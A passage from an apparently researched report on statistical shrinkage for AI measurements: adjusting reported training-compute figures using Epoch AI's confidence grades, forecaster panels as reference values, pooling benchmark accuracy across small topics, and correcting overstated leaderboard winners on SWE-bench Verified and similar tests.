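Kearns also suggests that many flawed benchmarks together should give a better estimate of ability "simply by the law of large numbers". That is true only if their flaws are independent. If a developer publishes only the best of many attempts on every benchmark, or if several sets of test questions have leaked into the training data, the errors all inflate the scores. The reference and the report are then both too high, and their agreement makes the report look more reliable than it is. Results from independent testers make a safer reference.

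### Can a panel of forecasters do better?

Forecasters can use information that a trend or a table of scores leaves out, such as a developer's plans for a new data center. Groups of them are hard to beat on ordinary world events. In April 2026, the median forecast of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, was still ahead of every AI system on ForecastBench's leaderboard.

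Market prices, which combine many people's judgments, also do well. On Murphy's questions from prediction markets and similar sites, repeating the crowd's estimate scored 81.5 on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. Murphy's full AI system scored 83.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in its survey is substantially underestimating AI progress. Pulling an estimate from a new benchmark report toward such a median would, on average, make it too low.

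An analyst can correct for an expert panel's bias if the panel has a track record. Suppose that on ten earlier questions the true scores averaged 12 points above the panel's median, and the differences had a standard deviation of 8 points. The reference for the next question should be the median plus 12, with a standard deviation of a little over 8. This assumes that the bias will continue, which is doubtful once the experts have seen how far off they were.

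Disagreement within the panel is a poor substitute for a track record when setting τ. Forty experts who all extend the same old trend will agree closely and be wrong together, so using the range of their answers as τ will shrink the estimate too much. The forecasts should also predate the report, because if the experts have already seen it, their median partly reflects the figure it is supposed to check.

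### Two experiments with machine forecasts

Two 2026 experiments tested different reference values on a large scale. Both used AI systems to estimate the probability of future events and ran each question several times. They measured accuracy partly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

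Murphy asked an AI agent to forecast each question in five separate runs, then used a hierarchical model to pull the average of those runs toward a reference specific to the question. For market questions this was the crowd's estimate, and for others it was how often questions of that type had come true. With K runs that vary by σ², the weight on their average is

w = Kτ² / (Kτ² + σ²)

so the forecast moves further when the runs disagree. Murphy also tested a simpler rule of the same kind and tuned it on ForecastBench by checking which settings best predicted questions left out of the tuning. The best setting was no shrinkage at all.

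The references may still have been good, because the agent had already seen the crowd's estimate or the base rate before forecasting, and pulling the result toward the same figure would probably have counted it twice. When Murphy withheld these figures from the agent, the default reference became 50%, which contains no information about the question, and tuning again resulted in no shrinkage. An earlier version of the paper reports that shrinkage toward 50% improved the Brier score on a separate set of 113 questions but made it worse on ForecastBench.

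Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, took their reference from other questions. They started with 1,587 test questions and had a language model write related ones for each, which produced clusters of about seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast every question ten times. The researchers then used the James–Stein method to pull a single forecast of each question toward its cluster's average, with the variation between runs as the estimate of σ². They compared this with several alternatives:

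| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of ten runs of the same question | −6.57% |
| Smallest change that makes related forecasts consistent | −2.79% |
| Shrinkage toward the cluster average, with a separate σ² for each question | −1.64% |
| Shrinkage toward zero | −1.21% |
| Shrinkage toward the cluster average | −0.88% |
| Shrinkage toward the cluster average, on log-odds | +2.31% |

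Shrinking toward the cluster average gained almost nothing, and shrinking toward zero, which ignores how the questions are related, did slightly better. The cluster average was a poor target because each cluster contained a question's opposite and sets of nested events, and some also contained a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. If an event has a 90% chance, its opposite has a 10% chance, and their average of 50% is a bad reference for both. Anyone who read the two questions would know beforehand that their answers would differ, so the questions weren't exchangeable.

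The James–Stein weight probably limited the damage, because forecasts within a cluster were often far apart and the method adjusts scattered values less. But the method doesn't account for the logical pattern in the scatter.

The related questions did contain useful information in their logical relationships to each other. For example, the right reference for an event is one minus the forecast for its opposite. Using such relationships to make the forecasts consistent improved the Brier score about three times as much as shrinking them toward the cluster average.

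Shrinkage therefore failed to help in the two experiments for different reasons. Murphy's references addressed the question being forecast, but the forecasts already included them or they were uninformative. The cluster averages that Yuan and colleagues used added new information, but about a different quantity from the one being estimated. Repeated runs of one question are exchangeable, and averaging them worked much better than any of the shrinkage rules they tried.

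## How should a reported training-compute figure be adjusted?

Before adjusting a compute figure, an analyst has to find out how it was produced. The method affects the likely size of the error and determines whether the figure already includes the kind of information that shrinkage would add. Epoch AI's database is a good place to start because it has fields for estimation method and confidence.

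### Three routes to an estimate

When a developer doesn't state a model's training compute, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. This gives

training compute = 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

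where each token counts as an example and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the training compute is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get a figure 18 times too high.

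The formula covers only the training stages whose data the analyst counts. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses it to compare the compute of several models and warns that the figures cover different stages. The figure for its own model omits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, while the one for MiniCPM5 2B omits the earlier pretraining. Such omissions always make the total too low, so they are systematic errors that shrinkage can't correct.

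If the size of the model or its dataset is unknown, an analyst can start from the hardware, as Epoch did for GPT-4:

training compute = chip-time × peak speed × utilization

OpenAI said that it trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is a day of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. OpenAI didn't state the number format, but Epoch assumes that a major company would have used 16 bits in 2020. It also assumes a utilization of 30%:

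2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch considers utilization of 30% to 50% typical. If that range were a 90% interval, utilization would contribute a standard error of 0.07 orders of magnitude. An unknown number format can contribute much more. Epoch says the format could change the compute estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, by a factor of four. If the two extremes were equally likely, the format alone would contribute a standard error of 0.30 orders of magnitude.

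Actual utilization can also fall outside the typical range. Epoch AI calculated a utilization of about 23% for DeepSeek-V3 by comparing its operation count with the 2,048 chips and 55 days that DeepSeek reported. An analyst who knew only the hardware and assumed 30% to 50% would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* applied both methods to several models and found that the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This shows that the methods are consistent, but both totals would still be too low if both methods left out the same training stage.

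For many closed models, neither calculation is possible, so Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute would usually produce the new model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. This assumes that the new model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. Training methods improve over time, so the method tends to overestimate compute for later models. Epoch gave this as its reason for not inferring a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on the extra compute they use when answering.

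### What do the confidence grades mean?

Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three grades, which it has defined as 90% intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. These intervals extend roughly 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude each way. A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so dividing by 1.645 gives a σ of 0.30, 0.61 or 0.91 orders of magnitude.

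But a grade doesn't always describe the compute figure. Epoch grades each entry by the least certain of its training compute, parameter count and dataset size, ignoring blank fields. If a developer states a model's compute outright but an analyst can only guess the dataset size, the entry could be graded Speculative even though the compute figure is almost exact. Taking σ from the grade would then shrink a good figure far too much. When the grade seems to conflict with the notes on how Epoch reached the estimate, the notes are a better guide.

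Epoch also labels the GPT-4 estimate inconsistently, as Speculative in its documentation but as "low-precision" in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, where "speculative" is used for weaker estimates. If "low-precision" corresponds to Likely, the two labels imply values of σ² that differ by a factor of 2.25.

### An illustrative report of 10²⁷ FLOP

Suppose a source reports that a new model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The trend for comparable models suggests 10^25.8 (6.3 × 10²⁵), and true values have a spread of 0.4 orders of magnitude around it. All of these numbers are invented. The report is 1.2 orders of magnitude above the reference, and the weight formula determines how much of that distance to keep:

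| Grade of the report | σ | Weight | Adjusted estimate (FLOP) | 90% interval after adjustment (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.30 | 0.63 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 9.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.30 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.16 | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4.0 × 10²⁶ |

For the Likely report, the calculation is 25.8 + 0.30 × 1.2 = 26.16, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the Confident report loses almost two-thirds of its raw value, because the adjustment keeps 63% of a distance on the logarithmic scale, not 63% of the FLOP.

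These estimates are medians, so the true value is as likely to be above as below. The average is higher because the distribution in raw FLOP has a long upper tail. For the Speculative report, the average is 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 40% above the median. An analyst adding up the compute of many models should therefore add the averages.

The original report of 10²⁷ FLOP is outside all three adjusted intervals, which is a reason to doubt the reference as well as the report. If the spread and the errors are right, a Confident report should be this far above the trend only about once in 120 models, a Likely report about once in 20, and a Speculative one about once in 9. A rough report can easily be ten or more times too high by chance, but if a good report is this far from the trend, the analyst should look for evidence that the trend has changed before settling on a value between the two. If someone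 picked out the report as the most striking of a hundred, a gap this large would be unsurprising.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed spread:

| Spread around the trend | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.4 | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 9.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.8 | 7.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

Raising the spread from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the adjusted estimate by 4.9 for a Confident report, 4.4 for a Likely one and 2.9 for a Speculative one. An analyst therefore needs a better reason for choosing a spread than that it seems reasonable.

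Historical data give a rough idea of its size. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted separate trends to 60 ordinary milestone models and 19 unusually large ones from 2016 to 2022. The trends explained 48% and 66% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, respectively. Assuming the models came out at a steady rate, the remaining scatter had a standard deviation of about 1.1 orders of magnitude for the ordinary models and 0.4 for the large ones.

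That makes 0.4 plausible for a model the analyst already knows to be among the largest, but not for AI models in general. The evidence is weak, though. The scatter includes errors in the estimates, so the true spread is smaller than the scatter. But Sevilla and colleagues chose the large models partly because their compute stood out from that of nearby models, which may have made the group look more uniform than it was.

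The trend in the largest training runs isn't a suitable reference for most models either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates growth of 4.6 times a year in the largest run's compute. It also finds that in a typical past year, only about three notable models used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Unless an analyst knows that a model is one of those few, they should use a reference below the trend and a larger spread.

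### Has the estimate already been adjusted?

Some published figures already contain a reference value. For example, an estimate inferred from benchmarks depends on how much compute other models needed to get similar scores. An analyst who then pulls it toward the compute of those models counts the same information twice. The estimate and the reference will agree closely, and the formula will treat them as independent evidence. If each has a standard error of 0.4, the standard error of the adjusted estimate will appear to be only 0.28, although the analyst has learned nothing new.

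Adjusting a figure twice can also move the estimate too far. Suppose someone calculates 10²⁷ FLOP from a leaked chip count, decides that this is implausible, and moves it halfway, on a log scale, to a trend value of 10^25.8 before publishing. The published figure is 10^26.4, or 2.5 × 10²⁶. A reader who doesn't know about this adjustment and also moves the figure halfway to the trend gets 1.3 × 10²⁶. If one adjustment was right, the reader's estimate is too low by a factor of two.

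This can happen with Epoch's figures, because its analysts may combine compute estimates inferred from benchmarks with what they know about the developer's computing resources. In other cases there is hardly any direct report to adjust. Epoch's figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 comes from estimates for earlier Anthropic models and the scale of rivals such as GPT-4.5. It is closer to a reference value than a measurement, so shrinking it toward those same models would make no sense.

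Epoch advises analysts studying how benchmark scores depend on compute to leave out the compute estimates it inferred from benchmarks. Epoch made those estimates using a curve that relates scores to compute, so the models lie near that curve, and including them would make compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is. Analysts can use the estimation-method field to remove these estimates, and also to identify which figures to leave out when building a reference for shrinkage.

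An inferred figure is still useful if the reference comes from different information. For example, a trend over time fitted only to operation counts is mostly independent of a model's benchmark scores. If the figure's author has already adjusted it, it is best to recover the original calculation and shrink that once.

### Why GPT-5 broke the trend

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously increased compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about one-fifteenth of that.

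If that estimate is right and a source had reported it with a Likely grade, a reference of 10²⁷ and a spread of 0.4 would have given an adjusted figure of 4.4 × 10²⁶, almost seven times too high. Shrinkage would have inflated an accurate low figure here, though it is often used to tone down sensational ones.

Epoch's explanation is that the best way to allocate compute had changed. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, as for the later stages, called post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods could cut pretraining compute tenfold without reducing performance. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage with competitors catching up,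 so it used a smaller model.

An analyst could have known some of this before GPT-5 came out, because o1 had already used the new methods. The analyst could then have taken GPT-5 out of its usual comparison group, or at least assumed a larger spread. But Epoch published its explanation after the release, and how far OpenAI would cut pretraining would have been much harder to predict.

The problem extended beyond GPT-5. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over the two and a half years after GPT-4. Yet Epoch says that most state-of-the-art models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The models with the most compute often weren't the best ones. An analyst who assumed that a leading model would be on the trend for the largest runs would typically have set the reference at least 18 times too high.

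Epoch's own figures show how hard it is to compare two uncertain estimates. Its older list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, slightly less than its later figure for GPT-5. Taken literally, these numbers contradict Epoch's conclusion that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But the older figure is listed among estimates inferred from benchmarks, a method that underestimates the compute of models that perform poorly for their size. GPT-4.5 may well be one of them. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a rival model from Anthropic. By September 2025, Epoch expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's, which was roughly $500 million. That suggests several times more compute than the list gives.

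Epoch thinks OpenAI likely used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, so the ranking would probably reverse if it included experiments as well as the final run.

### How accurate have compute estimates been?

The most systematic check concerns the benchmark method. Epoch AI took models with known compute, left out one model or family at a time, and estimated the missing values from the rest. It published these examples:

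| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Inferred from benchmarks (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
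| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

Epoch reports an average error of a factor of 2.2 across all its tests, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The seven examples have a root-mean-square error of 0.36 orders of magnitude. If σ were 0.36, 90% of estimates would be within a factor of about four of the true value, so the method would fall between the Confident and Likely grades. In the 10²⁷ example, with a spread of 0.4, the weight would be 0.55 and the adjusted estimate would be 2.9 × 10²⁶.

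The seven examples cover only six models, all with known compute, and Epoch needs the method for closed models, which may be quite different. At least one of the "known" values is itself a calculation, since Epoch multiplied the largest Llama model's published parameter count by the amount of data. Five of the seven estimates are too high, and on average the seven are too high by a factor of 1.4, but a difference that size could easily be chance.

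An estimate published before the developer disclosed the actual figure is a stricter test, and one exists for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek built this reasoning model from DeepSeek-V3 and released it in January 2025 without saying how much the extra training cost. Epoch AI estimated that the first phase of reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that all training after DeepSeek-V3 cost about $1 million. Its analyst thought the cost estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

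DeepSeek's researchers later gave more details in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* reports the disclosed cost as $294,000, so Epoch's estimate was 3.4 times too high.

The compute estimate was probably much further off. Epoch had assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question, because DeepSeek had used those numbers of questions and answers in earlier work. Epoch named this as its biggest uncertainty but discussed an error of only a factor of two. A full version of the paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 10,400 steps with 32 questions and 16 answers each. That makes 5.3 million answers, compared with 524 million under Epoch's assumptions. If the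 answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch assumed, the first phase took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and the estimate was nearly 100 times too high. If they were twice as long, it was still about 50 times too high.

The cost estimate was closer because another error partly canceled this one. Epoch had assumed that the chips would be about as efficient in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, where utilization was 23%. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Epoch used, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours. The chips could have performed 7.9 × 10²³ operations in that time at peak speed, so the disclosed number of answers implies a utilization of at most a few percent.

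Epoch's estimate for the first phase was 100 times too high, but it made the model's total compute only about 20% too high because DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same error in the pretraining estimate would have made the total almost 100 times too high. An analyst should therefore calculate σ for the total, since adding up the stages' percentage errors would give small stages far too much influence.

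Many more checks exist for carbon emissions, which analysts reconstruct from some of the same hardware details. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) compared its estimates of training emissions with the figures developers disclosed for 292 models. After removing the lowest and highest 5% of errors, it found that 74% of estimates were within a factor of two and 82% within a factor of three. If the errors followed a bell curve, having 74% within a factor of two would imply about 93% within a factor of three, so large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, even after the most extreme ones have been removed. Some of these large errors may be in the disclosures, which *Hugging Carbon* describes as often inconsistent.

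A few emissions estimates have been very inaccurate. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) cites a 2021 analysis by Patterson and colleagues that lowered an estimate of training emissions 88-fold by using actual values for Google's hardware and electricity supply. Part of that error came from the carbon intensity of the electricity, which doesn't affect compute, but the example still shows how inaccurate a standard assumption can be when a developer's equipment is unusual.

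These checks are too few and too indirect to test Epoch's grades. The DeepSeek-R1 estimate had no grade, the benchmark test covers only one method, and emissions are a different quantity. A proper test would compare many graded compute figures with later disclosures. With 25 such comparisons for one grade, an analyst would have about an 80% chance of detecting that a supposed 90% interval covers only 70% of cases. Until someone does this, it is sensible to repeat the adjustment using one grade higher and one grade lower. For the Likely report of 10²⁷ FLOP, the adjusted estimates then range from 9.9 × 10²⁵ to 3.6 × 10²⁶.

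## Does shrinkage make benchmark scores more accurate?

Researchers can test a method of estimating benchmark scores by hiding most of a test's questions, estimating a model's score from the rest, and comparing the estimate with the full result. Few compute figures allow such a check. In checks of this kind, shrinkage clearly improved estimates of a model's accuracy on small topics. It removed much less of the overstatement in winning leaderboard scores than methods that resample the tasks did.

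### Accuracy on a small topic

A large test may contain only ten questions on the topic a user cares about, and a raw score on ten questions can have a standard error of 16 points. A regression can predict a model's accuracy on that topic from its results on other topics, but the prediction will be wrong if the model is unusually good or bad at this one. For each topic, Fogliato and colleagues use the weight formula to combine the raw score with the prediction.

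Suppose a model answers 80% of a topic's questions correctly, the regression predicts 60%, and true accuracies vary around such predictions with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten questions, the raw score gets a weight of 0.38 and the combined estimate is 68%. With 100 questions, the weight rises to 0.86 and the estimate to 77%.

The approach comes from survey statistics, where researchers estimate figures such as the average income of a small town partly from data on other places. Fogliato and colleagues knew of no earlier extensive test of it on model benchmarks.

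They estimate the spread by subtracting the sampling variance, as in the example of six models, but they measure each topic's distance from the score predicted for it. A regression fitted to a topic's own raw score would partly reproduce the luck in that score and make its predictions look too accurate. They therefore split the topics in half and predict each half with a regression fitted to the other.

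The researchers tested this on 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Four of the datasets had no topics, so the researchers grouped questions with similar text in those. They used four small open models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. For each dataset, they drew a small sample of questions, estimated every model's accuracy on every topic, and compared the estimates with the scores on the full dataset. They repeated this 1,000 times.

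On average, the combined estimate had a mean squared error 30% lower than the raw score and 20% lower than the regression. Achieving the same 30% reduction with raw scores alone would take about 1.4 times as many questions. The full datasets included the sampled questions, which made the raw scores look slightly more accurate than they were, so the true gain may be a little larger.

A second experiment gave every topic the same number of questions. The table shows the mean squared error relative to the raw score, as the median across datasets:

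| Questions per topic | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With 50 questions per topic, the regression was much less accurate than the raw score, but combining the two still improved accuracy. The improvement was equivalent to adding about two questions per topic in the first row and eight in the last.

The gain is smaller than the weight formula implies. If the regression's errors were independent of the raw score's and the weights were ideal, the relative errors would be about 0.47, 0.51 and 0.60. The errors aren't fully independent, because the regression is fitted to the same noisy scores. The weights are also rough. The usual variance formula leaves a perfect score unadjusted, even though a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets all ten questions right about 11% of the time.

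The complicated regression may not have been necessary. When the researchers removed groups of features one at a time, they found that the model's identity and its stated confidence in its answers mattered most, while the text of the questions contributed little. The regression was therefore mostly predicting that a model would do about as well on one topic as on the others. Fogliato and colleagues expect ordinary James–Stein shrinkage toward an overall average to perform similarly in such cases.

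### Where shrinkage hurt, and what its intervals mean

The results were less consistent on three datasets where the models had to write their answers. The combined estimate cut the mean squared error by 55% on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, and by 21% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. But it raised the error by 60% on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. The raw scores there were typically within about 3 points of the truth, while the regression was off by about 14. The ideal weight on the raw score would have been about 0.95, which would have kept the combined estimate close to the raw score. The estimated weights were probably too low for some topics, so the combined estimates moved too far toward the regression's inaccurate predictions.

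Shrinkage also made the 95% confidence intervals about 20% narrower. On most datasets, at least 90% of these intervals contained the true accuracy, slightly below the target. However, the method is designed to give 95% coverage only on average across topics, while an interval for a raw score is designed to give it on each topic separately. The shrunken intervals that miss could therefore belong to the same few topics every time, those where the model is unusually strong or weak.

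That makes the combined estimates risky for someone who wants to know about one topic, especially one they picked because its result looked unusual. Fogliato and colleagues warn that people who care about only some of the topics shouldn't choose a method based on its average error across all of them.

Another option is to give no estimate when there are too few questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents the software package evalstats, which prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That avoids misleading precision, but a user who has to decide with ten questions still needs an estimate. On most of the datasets, shrinkage gave a better one than the raw score.

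### Pooling with a hierarchical model

HiBayES, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a hierarchical model to pool an AI model's results. It arranges them in levels, such as questions within subdomains and subdomains within broader domains, so that results in one subdomain inform the estimates for related ones. It outputs a full posterior distribution for each level. Pilditch, who works at the institute, reports that HiBayES gives better-calibrated uncertainty than conventional methods.

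A later tool by Pilditch uses the same kind of model to decide when a test can stop. In a trial with about 200 questions repeated ten times each, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by an average of 0.6 points. But the shortened tests used a subset of the same runs, and both sets of scores were plain averages, so the trial shows that many of the runs were unnecessary, not that pooled estimates are closer to an AI model's true ability.

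Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present an alternative called HIP-LLM, which pools results only within a domain. They assume that coding and law depend on different skills, so a model's results in Python inform its estimate for C++ but not its estimate for legal questions.

Given a domain average and a pooling strength, HIP-LLM uses beta-binomial shrinkage to pull each subdomain's success rate toward that average. This kind of pooling can make an estimate worse when data are scarce.

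Suppose a model typically solves 80% of coding tasks but only 50% of those in one rare programming language, and pooling has the same effect as adding 40 imaginary tasks solved at the 80% rate. With ten real tasks in that language, the pooled estimate averages 74%, which is 24 points too high. The raw score is more accurate on average, since it has no bias and a standard error of 16 points. With 400 real tasks, the pooled estimate averages 53% and the bias hardly matters.

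Scarce data make it hard to tell how much pooling is justified. If an AI model has tried only ten tasks in each of three languages, we can't tell from the results whether its true success rates are similar across languages. The prior for the pooling strength then largely determines how much the estimates are pooled.

HIP-LLM deals with this by using a range of priors and reporting the range of results. In the programming example, if the model solves five of the ten tasks, pooling strengths between 5 and 40 give estimates between 60% and 74%. This range shows readers that the choice of prior matters a great deal. By contrast, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that HiBayES uses a single uninformative prior.

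The paper illustrates the idea with a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. A prior of two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails gives an estimate of 36%. If the prior can have anywhere from one to three of each, the formula gives a range from 29% to 43%. The paper reports 31% to 38%, which doesn't match its formula.

HIP-LLM also estimates the chance that a model will complete a series of tasks without failing, and a small bias in the estimated success rate can have a large effect on that chance. A model that succeeds on 95% of tasks has a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row, assuming the tasks are independent. If pooling wrongly raises the estimated success rate to 97%, the estimated chance rises to 54%.

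### Correcting the winner of a leaderboard

Small topics and leaderboard winners need different tests, because a method that reduces the average error over 200 topics may still overestimate the top result. Xu and colleagues tried to measure and remove the overestimate at the top of a ranking, and compared shrinkage with several alternatives.

Their preferred method resamples the tasks. The main example is SWE-bench Verified, for which they had the results of 173 systems on each of 500 tasks. A system here means a language model together with the software that runs it. The calculation has four steps:

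1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the systems by their scores on those tasks.
3. Record how far the winner's score on this sample exceeds the same system's score on all 500 tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller sample has more noise.

The computer draws a sample of tasks and scores every system on it using that system's own results. If the sample includes tasks that are easy for every system, all the scores rise together, so the method accounts for the correlation between systems' scores without modeling it.

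The standard version of this method, the bootstrap, draws as many tasks as the benchmark holds and treats the gaps in the observed scores as real. If two equally good systems score 78% and 80% by luck, it treats one as two points better, so they swap places too rarely and it underestimates the role of luck. Drawing only 268 tasks adds noise relative to those gaps, so close competitors swap places more often.

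Xu and colleagues simulate two models that truly solve 50% and 50.5% of tasks. On a 500-task test, the worse model wins 43% of the time, and the winning score is 1.23 points too high on average. The correction reduces this error to 0.22 points. When the true gap is 10 points, the better model almost always wins and the real bias is less than 0.01 points, but the correction still subtracts 0.18 points, so it slightly overcorrects.

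The size of the smaller sample is a matter of judgment. Xu and colleagues raise the number of tasks to the power 0.9, which gives 268 for a 500-task test. With the power 0.5, each sample would have 22 tasks, and the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 1.12 to 1.90 points. Of the six powers they tried, 0.9 gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks, so it is a cautious choice. Resampling therefore replaces the choice of a prior with the choice of a sample size, although in simulations with closely matched models the error changed little across this range of powers.

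### How much were the winning scores overstated?

The two systems tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified each scored 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores to 78.3%, a drop of 0.9 points, which is the average of the corrections for first and second place. The third system's score falls from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the gap between it and the leaders shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

In resampled rankings, each of the two leaders finished first about 30% of the time, and the third system did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues place 13 of the 173 systems in a leading group whose order the test can't determine. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Those seven increases may have reflected real improvements, but their size alone was weak evidence of that.

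The size of the correction varied greatly across the 14 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 82.93% |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 65.93% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67% | 71.17% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 78.30% |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 98.07% |
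| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 79.71% |

The corrections ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were larger than one point. Short tests generally needed the largest corrections, but the telecom test needed little correction because its leader was far ahead. Longer tests would reduce the overstatement, but the researchers estimate roughly that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring the expected overstatement of the first-place score down to half a point.

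To check the corrections, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks into random halves 200 times. They used one half to rank the systems and calculate the correction, then scored the winner on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the winner's mean error from 2.38 points to 0.73 and cut the errors for second to fifth place by about half.

An error of 2.38 points is larger than is typical of the full leaderboards, because half a benchmark has about 1.4 times as much of this bias as a whole one and a few short tests raise the average. The median error was 1.9 points before the correction and 0.4 after it. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the error was 7.8 points before the correction and still 3.2 after it.

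The correction reduced the error in the winner's score on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. It increased the error on the telecom test, from 0.2 points to 0.4, and on the pooled LiveBench test, from 0.2 to 0.6. Both had a clear leader, and the method tends to subtract too much when there is one. The 14 results aren't fully independent, since the pooled LiveBench test combines three of the others.

### Shrinkage against resampling and sample splitting

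In real data nobody knows a system's true score, so Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation. They gave each of the 173 systems an ability and each task a difficulty that affected all the systems, basing both on the real SWE-bench Verified results. They excluded 28 tasks that every system had solved or every system had failed, leaving 472. They then generated 100 artificial leaderboards and corrected each winner's score in four ways.

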